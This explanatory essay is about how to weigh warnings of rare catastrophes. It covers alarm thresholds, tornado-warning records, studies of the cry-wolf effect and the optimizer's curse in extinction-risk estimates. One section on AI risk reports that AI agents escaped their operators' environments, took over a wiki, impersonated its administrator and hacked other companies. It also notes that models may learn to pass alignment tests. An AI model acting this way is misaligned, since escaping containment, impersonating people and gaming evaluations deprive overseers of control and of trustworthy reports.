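Some ranges come from good data. Alexander also discusses Fidel Castro, whose chance of dying in any given year could be looked up in an actuarial table. People who expected Castro to die eventually were not proved wrong when he reached 90, but they would have had to reconsider if he had reached 150. No such table exists for an untested drug or for future AI systems, so the source has to propose a range and defend it.

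The doctor could also describe a mechanism. Perhaps the liver can clear only so much of the drug, and the excess builds up in the blood. That would explain why 500 mg could be harmless and 1,000 mg deadly, and the patient would know what to measure.

A good intermediate sign can be more informative than a long run of safe doses. Suppose a blood test is abnormal 80% of the time when the next dose would be fatal and 20% of the time otherwise. After five safe doses, an abnormal result would raise the risk of the next dose from 6.7% to 22%, and a normal result would lower it to 1.8%. The doctor should say beforehand which results would be worrying, because it is easy to find something odd in a blood test afterwards.

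### Have people who warn about AI cried wolf?

Alexander had AI in mind. Critics say people feared AI models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and that each size turned out to be safe. At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world.

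The charge became common again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Philip Ball, a British science writer, replied in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and argues that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI poses many real risks but thinks constant talk about the end of the world has made the situation worse.

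Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, makes the accusation most directly. He says that AI companies have been announcing unimaginable risks for years, largely to advertise how powerful their products are, and that "none of that has come to pass". His list of failures also includes Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars. These were optimistic promises by other people on other subjects, so they are very weak evidence about a warning from an Anthropic researcher. Jones does think that AI systems building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure are serious risks, and complains that the exaggeration makes them harder to take seriously.

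To decide whether someone has cried wolf, we need to know what they predicted. Early in 2025, a writer who shares the worry about AI looked for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. None of the accusations of crying wolf that the writer had collected cited one. Several cited proposals to regulate models above a certain size, which are not predictions that such models would be disastrous. The writer then asked for examples on Twitter and received none that qualified.

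Some replies came close. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations as a possible threat to human existence if seriously misaligned (pursuing aims their makers did not intend). Meta had already released a model above the lower limit for anyone to download. Someone also said that the protest group StopAI had once claimed that every model above 10²³ operations risked causing extinction, and had later removed the claim from its website. The writer could not confirm this but found it believable. Such low limits were mistakes, and they are a modest reason to trust the same people less when they propose another limit.

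Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly agreed with the writer. The search also covered only specific predictions, so it could not find people whose warnings were alarming but vague. The writer noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to say when the disaster will come, and that this could be either honesty or an excuse. The search therefore gives some reason to doubt that there is a long list of failed AI predictions, but it doesn't show that the people giving warnings have a good record.

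Some of them have now given ranges of years. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, expected systems smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043. The writer who made the search accepted a stricter test, agreeing that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years.

Others have said they fear later AI systems rather than present ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned" and explained why he was still very worried about later ones. By September 2026 he put the chance that AI would kill everyone within about ten years at 10%. The good behaviour of the 2025 models is not evidence against his view, because he and his critics both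 expected it.

### Why the current risk is low

A safe step is more reassuring if we know why it was safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, carried a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. All three work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

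If they are right, the models are like a patient who is well because the dose is still small. The doctor and the patient both expect a small dose to be harmless, so the patient's health does little to settle their disagreement about a large one. If the models had been safe mainly because of good safeguards, their record would have been better evidence about stronger models, at least for as long as the safeguards kept working.

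Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones, but it also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. The argument from earlier models is reasonable if each model closely resembles the last, and much weaker if one of them is a large jump, like an increase in dose from 500 to 1,000 mg.

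Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. That is a serious problem for anyone relying on early signs, because a finding of low risk isn't reassuring if the methods would give the same result when the risk was higher.

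Some signs suggest that the danger is growing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since February. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automating AI research since its previous report. There can be good reasons for such a change, but outsiders should keep checking the old threshold as well, because a company can delay a warning by changing the threshold.

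During 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) also began to escape from the closed environments in which companies ran them. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) counts three major incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on their tasks, and some impersonated its administrator. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), written a year after the book of that name, includes such incidents among the changes it describes and reports that agents were hacking other companies by July. Jones was therefore wrong to write in October that fears of losing control had come to nothing, although these losses of control were small.

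It is harder to say how much the incidents support a warning of extinction. Moody thinks the word "rogue" wrongly treats software as a person. Someone who expects only careless companies and badly contained software would also have expected some escapes. If a person who feared extinction had given such incidents a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and a sceptic had given them 20%, the incidents would favour the first person's view by three to one. They would favour neither view if both had said 60%.

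Few people wrote down such numbers, and the companies' reassurances are no easier to score. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Companies do publish alignment test results, but she says it is hard to tell whether a good result means a model is safe or only that it learned to pass the test during training.

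## How readily a source raises the alarm

A doctor who warns before every dose will have warned before the fatal one, but her warnings don't help the patient tell which dose is dangerous. A doctor who waits for an abnormal blood test will warn less often and might say nothing before the fatal dose, but the patient learns far more from her warning when it comes. The doctors may differ in skill, meaning how well they tell dangerous doses from safe ones. They may also differ in their alarm threshold, the probability of danger at which they start to warn.

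The same distinction applies to smoke detectors. A less sensitive detector goes off less often over burnt toast but misses more fires. Only a better sensor can reduce false alarms without missing more fires. A long record of false alarms can therefore come from poor skill or from a low threshold, and a low threshold may be sensible.

### Two lookouts

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 possible dangers are real. A nervous lookout warns of 90% of the real dangers and 50% of the unreal ones. A quiet lookout warns of 40% of the real dangers and 2% of the unreal ones.

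| | Nervous lookout | Quiet lookout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 90 | 40 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 198 |
| Credence after a warning | 1.8% | 17% |
| Real dangers missed | 10 | 60 |
| Credence after silence | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The quiet lookout's warning is much stronger evidence of danger, but his silence is less reassuring because he says nothing about 60 of the 100 real dangers. When the nervous lookout stays silent, credence in danger falls by a factor of five, so he is the better one to ask whether it is safe to go to sleep.

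The quiet lookout has a higher threshold, but he is also more skilful. To see how much each matters, suppose each lookout scores every case by how dangerous it looks, and the scores for real dangers and harmless cases form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. Skill is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). The percentages above imply a distance of 1.3 for the nervous lookout and 1.8 for the quiet one.

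If the nervous lookout raised his threshold until he too caught only 40% of the real dangers, he would warn of about 6% of the unreal ones, and his warning would lift credence to 6%. The rest of the gap, from 6% to 17%, is due to skill. If the quiet lookout instead lowered his threshold until he caught 90% of the real dangers, he would warn of 30% of the unreal ones, and his warning would lift credence to only 2.9%. His skill would be the same as before, even though he would have given thousands of false alarms.

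### Tornado warnings before and after 2012

The US National Weather Service records both its tornado warnings and the tornadoes it missed, so outsiders can tell whether its threshold for warning or its skill has changed. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) applies the bell-curve model to the records from 1986 to 2016. Skill improved in the early 1990s, most likely because of new radar. In the late 1990s, forecasters caught more tornadoes mainly by warning on weaker evidence.

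In 2012 the forecasters raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings, apparently in response to calls for fewer false alarms after a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. Severe thunderstorm warnings, where there was no such pressure, changed little in 2012, which supports this explanation. The forecasters gave advance warning of about 66% of tornadoes from 2008 to 2011, but only 51% from 2013 to 2016, and the average notice fell from nearly 19 minutes to under 16. A smaller share of their warnings were false, though, and when Brooks and Correia combined the figures, they found about the same skill as before.

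After 2012, a tornado warning was stronger evidence of a tornado, and the absence of a warning was weaker evidence of safety. A listener who still relied on the record from before 2012 would have worried too little whether or not there was a warning. The same could happen with a scientist who becomes more reluctant to speak after critics mock her for a false alarm.

### Twelve warnings out of how many?

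The likelihood ratio depends on the share of unreal dangers that a lookout warns about, which is 50% for the nervous lookout and 2% for the quiet one. The two look fairly similar on the false-alarm ratio, which is meteorologists' term for the share of warnings that prove false. It is 98% for the nervous lookout and 83% for the quiet one.

You can't work out what share of unreal dangers a source warns about from a list of its warnings, because the list leaves out the dangers it examined and dismissed. Suppose a writer has published twelve warnings, all of them false alarms. If she examined fifteen dangers, none of them real, she warned about 80% of them. If she examined five hundred, also none of them real, she warned about 2.4%. Suppose also that she would warn about 90% of real dangers in either case. Starting from a prior of 1%, her next warning should raise credence to 1.1% if she examined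 fifteen dangers and to 27% if she examined five hundred. These figures don't allow for the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high.

Even the Weather Service has no count of the storms its forecasters considered without issuing a warning, so Brooks and Correia had to assume that a tenth of the situations considered produced a tornado. They called the figure arbitrary but thought the true one was unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 20%.

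A listener can ask a source which dangers it looked into and decided not to warn about. If it can't name any, it probably tends to raise the alarm too readily.

### Why a good source may have many false alarms

Randolph Nesse, who studies evolution and medicine at Arizona State University, uses smoke detectors to explain why healthy people have so much needless anxiety, pain and fever. In an example from *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever

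probability of a lion > cost of running / cost of an attack = 100/10,000 = 1%

If a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 100, a source should warn once the probability of the danger reaches 1%. Suppose it warns of a hundred dangers that each have a 2% chance of being real. Taking all the precautions costs 100, while taking none leads to an average loss of 200, so the warnings are well worth having even though typically 98 of them will be false alarms. If each precaution worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 2%, and these warnings would just break even.

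An animal that runs from any noise with at least a 1% chance of being a lion will also run from noises that are much more likely to be one, so fewer than 99% of its responses will be false alarms. Nesse's figure of 99% is right only for noises with exactly a 1% chance. If the animal heard equal numbers of noises with chances of 1%, 5% and 30%, it would run from them all and be wrong 88% of the time. A source that warns at a 1% chance can justify many false alarms, but if far fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings come true over a long enough record, its probabilities are too high, even if it says it is being careful.

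### Acting on a warning one hardly believes

A listener who gives the nervous lookout's warning a credence of only 1.8% may still be right to act on it. The next table gives the average total cost of dealing with the 10,000 possible dangers if each precaution costs 1 unit and works perfectly.

| Loss from each real danger without a precaution | Never act | Always act | Follow the nervous lookout | Follow the quiet lookout |
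|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5,240 | 1,438 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,040 | 6,238 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 7,040 | 12,238 |

When the loss is 20, obeying the nervous lookout leads to more than twice the total loss of ignoring him. When the loss is 200, he is the best guide available, even though 98% of his warnings are false. The quiet lookout's better judgement doesn't make up for the 60 dangers he misses.

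The nervous lookout's warning still justifies only 1.8% credence in every row. People arguing about a catastrophe sometimes confuse whether to believe a warning with whether to act on it. One side says the danger is too terrible to dismiss, and the other says it is too unlikely to take seriously. Both may be right, and they would do better to discuss how burdensome the precaution would be.

### What too low a threshold costs

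Small precautions can add up to a large cost when a source calls for them thousands of times. In *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, the economists Sutter and Simmons (2010) estimated the cost of time spent under American tornado warnings. From 1996 to 2004, the Weather Service issued about 3,500 warnings a year. Each lasted 41 minutes on average and covered a county of about 98,000 people, which comes to 234 million person-hours a year. At about $13 an hour, that time was worth $3 billion, nearly two-thirds of the total annual cost they calculated for tornadoes, while deaths accounted for $445 million.

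The $3 billion estimate is probably too high, because it treats every hour under a warning as lost, and many people carry on as normal. But false alarms still seem to cause much of the harm tornadoes do. Forecasters can reduce the harm from false alarms without missing more tornadoes. Since October 2007, the Weather Service has drawn its warnings around individual storms instead of whole counties, so fewer people have to stop work for each warning.

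Alarms can also do psychological harm. Nautilus reports that Carnation, Washington, declared a state of emergency in August 2023 after the alarm system for a Seattle-owned dam failed for the sixth time. The town's mayor said that many residents still suffered from post-traumatic stress after the first incident. According to *The evolution of personality disorders*, repeated alarms in people with an overactive fear response waste energy, disrupt the rest of life and damage the body in the long run.

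A threshold can also suit the source better than the listener, as Quiggin thought it did for officials over Y2K. Animals that listen to other species' alarm calls have a similar problem. In the model in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, the caller decides whether to flee and call based on its own predators and what it stands to lose, which may differ for the listener. A threshold can also go out of date. *Evolutionary psychiatry*, an article on Nesse's ideas, points out that human defences evolved when life was more dangerous, so they now produce a lot of unnecessary suffering. A source who learned when to worry in a more dangerous period may likewise warn too readily now.

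### Do false alarms stop people listening?

So far the listener has followed Bayes' rule, but real listeners may ignore a source that has been wrong too often, even when its warnings are worth acting on. That would be another drawback of a low threshold. Researchers have looked for this "cry wolf effect" mostly in weather warnings, where warnings and disasters are common enough to count.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) is the best-known evidence that people stop responding to warnings after false alarms. Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to allow for other differences between them. Where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. These are large effects, but the researchers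 had no data on whether anybody took shelter, so they inferred from the casualties that people had stopped responding. They also found that false alarms and short notice did about equal harm, so the Weather Service could not expect to save lives just by raising or lowering its warning threshold.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) completed 804 telephone interviews with households in counties affected by 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, calling within about a month of each event. The odds that a household had taken any protective action were about 18% lower for every additional ten percentage points in its county's false-alarm ratio. Yet people had little idea what their county's ratio was. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half the warnings were false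 in most of the areas. These ratings didn't predict what people did.

It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people from acting on warnings if people hardly noticed them. People may be responding to experiences they don't remember as false alarms, or the counties may have differed in some other way. The study covered 17 events, so it could compare at most 17 county false-alarm ratios, and only 11% of the sampled households took part. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution.

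*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 adults online in the south-eastern United States. On average, they guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the actual rate in their counties was about 87%. The actual rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action after a warning. Those who *thought* false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, possibly because people who take warnings seriously also notice more false alarms. When asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time and 44% said they would be more critical, so some agreed with both.

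This is weaker evidence against a cry wolf effect than the size of the survey suggests. The average respondent's county had received only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. A ratio based on so few warnings is a poor measure of how reliable people would find them, which tends to hide a real effect. Respondents may also misremember what they did or give answers that make them sound sensible.

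An experiment can avoid some of these problems by controlling the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had students play the manager of a road company. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) gives the details. On each of 60 winter nights, a student could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. Most of the students received advice from a computer, and LeClerc varied the chance of frost at which it recommended salting. Some students also saw the chance of frost.

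| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who got the most false alarms had average costs of $1,084, the same as a comparison group who had a temperature forecast and no advice. The students would have averaged about $960 if they had obeyed the computer every night, so there was a cry wolf effect. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no reliable difference to the students' costs, their trust or how often they took the advice. At 40% they took it less often, perhaps because the computer missed so many freezing nights.

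Telling the students the chance of frost helped more. At the 20% threshold, this information saved them $59 a night, and they followed the advice more often. LeClerc concluded that forecasters who want people to heed warnings should add probabilities rather than issue fewer warnings. His 354 students were playing for a few dollars, and the share of false alarms ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a source that is wrong 99 times in 100.

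Reviews of this research disagree. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) says that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond, provided they understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings prompt less action over time when many of them are false. False alarms probably reduce people's response to tornado warnings modestly, and by less than many forecasters fear.

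The cry wolf effect may be larger for catastrophes. In *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) built a simple computer model of a town with a flood-warning system. In the model, false alarms mattered most when the town had strong flood defences and few floods. People who live with tornadoes see them often enough to remember why the sirens exist, whereas someone who hears warnings about engineered pandemics has only the false alarms to go by.

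Even without a real pandemic to restore her credibility, the virologist can state a probability, which helped LeClerc's students. If she only tells a government to stockpile masks, people will judge her by whether a pandemic comes. If she also says the chance is 2% and the masks would be worth buying at 1%, people will know in advance that she expects a false alarm and why she is giving the warning anyway.

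## When the warnings are picked from a long list of possible dangers

Anyone who examines many dangers and publicises the highest estimates will tend to publicise overestimates, even if the errors are as likely to be too low as too high. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. A writer who examines five hundred dangers and warns about twelve looks more discriminating than one who warns about twelve out of fifteen, but she would have a top twelve even if her estimates were random, and a longer search gives her more chances to make one very large mistake.

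In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (Effective Altruism Forum, 11 June 2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal gives an example with two threats. Threat A has a 0.25% chance of causing human extinction and threat B has a 1% chance. An evaluator gets B almost right, at 1.1%, but overestimates A eightfold, at 2%. A therefore tops the list, and the public hears about a 2% risk that is really 0.25%. If the evaluator had instead underestimated A eightfold, at about 0.03%, B would have topped the list at 1.1% and few people would have heard about the mistake.

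The top estimate also tends to be too high when the threat ranked first really is the worst. If the evaluator had underestimated that threat, another might have ranked above it, so a threat that ranks first has probably been overestimated.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

The name comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper about how organisations choose between options. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment rises to about 2 (Muehlhauser, 2011, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*).

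The curse is weaker when one option really is much better than the rest, because ordinary errors can't change the order. It weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought, and they published a correction in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first printed, even though the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the average falls to 0.07.

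People show the same pattern when they estimate by eye. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes an experiment in which people looked at details of recent house sales, chose the house they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They overestimated significantly, compared with their estimates for single houses assigned to them at random. In a second experiment, people overestimated the prices of the houses they would go on to choose before they chose them, which suggests that they weren't just talking up a choice they had already made.

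The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the chooser expect too much from the choice, but does not make the choice itself a bad one. If all the estimates are about equally noisy, a government that can prepare for only one danger should still pick the one with the highest estimate. But if it is deciding whether to prepare at all, it needs to know how large the risk is, and an inflated estimate could lead it to buy a precaution that costs more than it is worth.

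### One hundred imaginary threats

To see how large the effect might be for human extinction, titotal simulated an evaluator who examines 100 threats. Their true risks follow a power law, in which large values are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve. No risk is below one in ten million, and risks ten times as large are ten times as rare. War deaths, earthquakes and asteroid impacts roughly follow power laws over some range, so titotal chose one for the simulation.

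Each of the evaluator's estimates is the true risk multiplied or divided by a random error. The errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. This standard deviation comes from surveys in which experts disagreed so much that, on some questions, the highest and lowest answers were 11 orders of magnitude apart.

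In one run, the top threat had an estimated risk of 6.64% and a true risk of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Over several thousand runs, the estimated risk of the top threat was too high by a median factor of about 60,000.

The size of the errors explains this number. The largest of 100 random errors is typically about two and a half standard deviations above the average, which here means nearly five orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 80,000. The true risks mostly lie within two orders of magnitude of one another, so a threat is very unlikely to reach the top of the list unless its risk has been enormously overestimated.

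titotal then varied the assumptions one at a time. With 10 threats the top one was about 1,000 times too high, and with 1,000 threats about a million times. Each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors multiplied the overestimate by about 100. Even an evaluator who underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000 still overestimated the top one about tenfold. The curse was weaker when the true risks had a longer tail, since the worst threat then stood further above the others. Combining a very long tail with only ten threats, smaller errors and a strong bias towards low estimates could make the top estimate too low.

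### How much the assumptions decide

The post drew a lot of criticism from other forum users. One of them, dan.pandori, objected that the range of true risks was too narrow and the range of errors too wide, and that this choice "fully explains your results". When another user questioned the claim about errors, dan.pandori admitted having only a weak case for making them smaller, beyond the point that averaging many people's estimates should remove some of the noise. A day later, titotal lengthened the tail of the true risks and reduced the standard deviation of the errors to 1.5 orders of magnitude. In one run with these settings, the worst threat was ten million times as dangerous as the mildest. The median overestimate fell but was still more than a factor of 100.

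The objection is still a good one. With the original settings, the chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true risk of 1% or more is about one in a thousand. So before the evaluator starts work, the model almost rules out the kind of danger that evaluators say they have found. Another commenter, Jack_S, made a similar point and added that nothing in the model lets evidence change anybody's estimate.

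A quite different model can produce about the same top estimate. Suppose the true risks follow the same power law but start at one in 10,000, and the errors have a standard deviation of only half an order of magnitude. The highest of 100 estimates will then typically be about 3%, but it will be only about four times too high. Someone who sees only the top estimate can't tell whether it is four or 60,000 times too high.

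Seeing the whole list would be of limited help, because a wide range of estimates could come from real differences between the dangers or from errors. Having two teams estimate the same dangers independently would be more useful. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong, so the size of their disagreements gives a rough idea of how noisy the estimates are, though it would not reveal errors that both teams share.

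titotal is open about most of this. The post calls the power law "a little dodgy", partly because the evidence for it compares large and small events of one kind, such as earthquakes, whereas the model compares different kinds of danger. It also admits that nobody can check the model against true extinction risks. The simulation gives a good reason to expect that the top estimate on a long, uncertain list is too high. It can't tell us whether to divide that estimate by four or by 60,000.

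### Shrinking an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what a listener would have expected before hearing it. How far to pull depends on how noisy the estimate is, compared with how much the true values vary:

weight on the estimate = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

corrected estimate = weight × estimate + (1 − weight) × prior

Both spreads are standard deviations. In titotal's February 2026 post *The best cause will disappoint you*, a simulation of 30 charities shows the formula working. The top charity's estimate was typically about 25% too high before the correction, and as likely to be too low as too high after it.

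It makes sense to put small probabilities on a base-10 logarithmic scale, because errors in estimating them are multiplicative. On this scale 1% is −2 and one in 100,000 is −5. Suppose a source puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and the listener's prior for dangers of this kind is centred on −5 with a standard deviation of 1. The listener therefore starts out about two-thirds sure that the risk is between one in a million and one in 10,000.

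If the source's errors have a standard deviation of 2, the estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2:

0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−5) = −4.4

That is about 4 in 100,000. If the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the weight is 0.8 and the result is −2.6, or about 0.25%. The same 1% claim shrinks by a factor of 250 in the first case and four in the second. How much to discount a warning therefore depends on how the source arrived at the number. A calculation from thousands of recorded asteroid impacts needs a much smaller correction than a product of six guesses.

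The next table shows how the answer changes with the prior. The source's estimate is 1% throughout.

| Centre of prior | Standard deviation of prior | Corrected estimate if the error is 2 | Corrected estimate if the error is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.004% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 0.63% |

These three listeners end up within a factor of three of one another when the estimate is good, but differ by a factor of 40 when it is poor. People who argue about a very uncertain danger may therefore be arguing mostly about their priors, and the source's estimate will do little to reduce their disagreement.

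The prior is also hard to justify. In a comment on titotal's June post, Jim Buhler said that he knew roughly how effective health projects in poor countries usually are, so a wildly impressive figure for a new one would make him suspicious. He saw no comparable knowledge about projects that aim to prevent extinction. This is the reference class problem again, since the listener has to decide which other dangers are similar before shrinking the estimate for this danger towards the estimates for those.

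The corrected figures understate the credence the warnings deserve. Each figure is the middle of the listener's range on a logarithmic scale, but the listener's credence should be the average of that range, which is higher. For the noisy estimate in the first row, the middle is 0.004% and the average is about 0.03%. For the better estimate, they are 0.25% and 0.43%. Using the middle as the credence would cut the noisy estimate by a factor of 250, when it should be cut by a factor of about 30.

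#### When the correction changes the order

Shrinking the estimates leaves their order unchanged if they are all equally noisy and the listener has the same prior for each danger. If some are much noisier than others, the order can change. Suppose the source gives 1% to a new technology, with an error of 2, and 0.3% to nuclear war, with an error of 0.5. With the prior in the table's first row, the estimate for the new technology falls to 0.004% and the estimate for nuclear war falls to about 0.1%, so nuclear war now ranks first.

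titotal tested this by making half of the 100 threats "speculative", with errors of two orders of magnitude, and the other half "grounded", with errors of one. The top speculative threat typically appeared 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one. In fact, the top grounded threat was four times as dangerous. By comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. titotal concludes that someone with Ord's estimates could reasonably rank nuclear war higher, if they thought the AI estimate was much less certain, but doesn't say that Ord should.

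The simulation assumes, however, that speculative threats are no more dangerous on average than grounded ones and vary no more widely. In the formula, the weight an estimate deserves depends on the ratio of its noise to the spread of the true risks. If estimates for new technologies are twice as noisy but the true risks also vary twice as much, those estimates deserve the same weight as estimates for other dangers. The risks of new technologies plausibly do vary more than those of natural dangers, since some technologies are harmless and one might be terrible. A listener therefore shouldn't rank a danger lower merely because it is hard to estimate.

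Jack_S also thinks a high but very uncertain estimate can be a reason to do more research. If a few million dollars of research could show whether a danger's probability is closer to 1% or one in a million, the money might be well spent even though the listener expects the lower answer.

### Estimates that need no second discount

The shrinkage formula has no term for the number of dangers the source examined. If the prior and the assumed error are right, a listener should have the same credence whether the source examined only this danger or rated it the highest of 100. This seems to contradict the simulation, in which a longer list made the overestimate much worse.

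The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this puzzle in 1994. The solution is that a longer list produces higher top estimates, and the formula cuts higher estimates by more. A source who examines 1,000 dangers is more likely to report a shocking figure than one who examines ten, but a listener who has shrunk that figure properly does not need to correct for the length of the list as well.

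But this is true only if the prior is sound. Senn (2008), in *A note concerning a selection "paradox" of Dawid's*, found that the answer depends on how one sets up the prior, a dependence he called "disturbing". According to *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025), several later analyses agree that selection seems not to matter because the usual priors treat the quantities as independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others.

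Real listeners are also unsure about the prior, so the rest of the list is informative. If a source has examined 100 dangers by the same method and put 99 of them near one in 100,000, a listener should centre the prior near that figure and be more suspicious of the single estimate of 1%. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) suggests a hierarchical model, which puts a prior on the prior itself so that the other cases help to set it. A listener should therefore still ask a source for its whole list, including the dangers it dismissed, but should use the list to improve the prior rather than to apply a separate penalty.

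A source may also have shrunk the estimate before publishing it. GiveWell, which recommends charities, multiplies the benefit found in a study of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence rests mainly on one experiment with surprisingly large results. titotal thinks adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake, since GiveWell has already allowed for one of the curse's causes. In the earlier example, a second correction would reduce the better estimate of 0.25% to about 0.08%.

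It is much less clear what people who estimate extinction risks do. titotal looked for cases where they had lowered an extreme estimate because the evidence was thin, and found none. Some may do it informally, for example by first thinking 20% and then saying 5% out of modesty. A listener who can't find out has to guess whether an estimate has already been lowered. In a 2011 passage quoted by a commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that even adjustments that look very conservative are usually too small when the inputs are rough guesses. He also thought people could rarely make the adjustment well with an explicit formula.

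If a virologist publicises only her highest estimates, her past warnings will probably have been too high, even if she is honest and unbiased. Suppose her record is long enough to show that they were about ten times too high, and a listener therefore divides her next estimate by ten. That discount already includes the effect of the optimizer's curse, so the listener should not discount again for the curse unless the virologist has since begun to search a longer list or make noisier estimates.

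### The specialist with a single warning

The curse can affect even someone who has only ever studied one danger. According to titotal, it would not affect a person who picked a danger at random and estimated it. But people rarely choose a career that way. They tend to study the danger they already rate highest, and interviewers ask them about it because other people have also rated it highly.

Suppose the true risk of some danger is 0.1%. A thousand students form a first impression of it, with errors that have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and are as likely to be low as high. Only the students who put the risk at 1% or more go on to study it. There are about 160 of them, and their median first impression is 2.6%, 26 times the true figure. The other 840 find other work, and nobody asks them about the danger again. Each specialist has given one warning, but the group was selected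 in much the same way as a top twelve.

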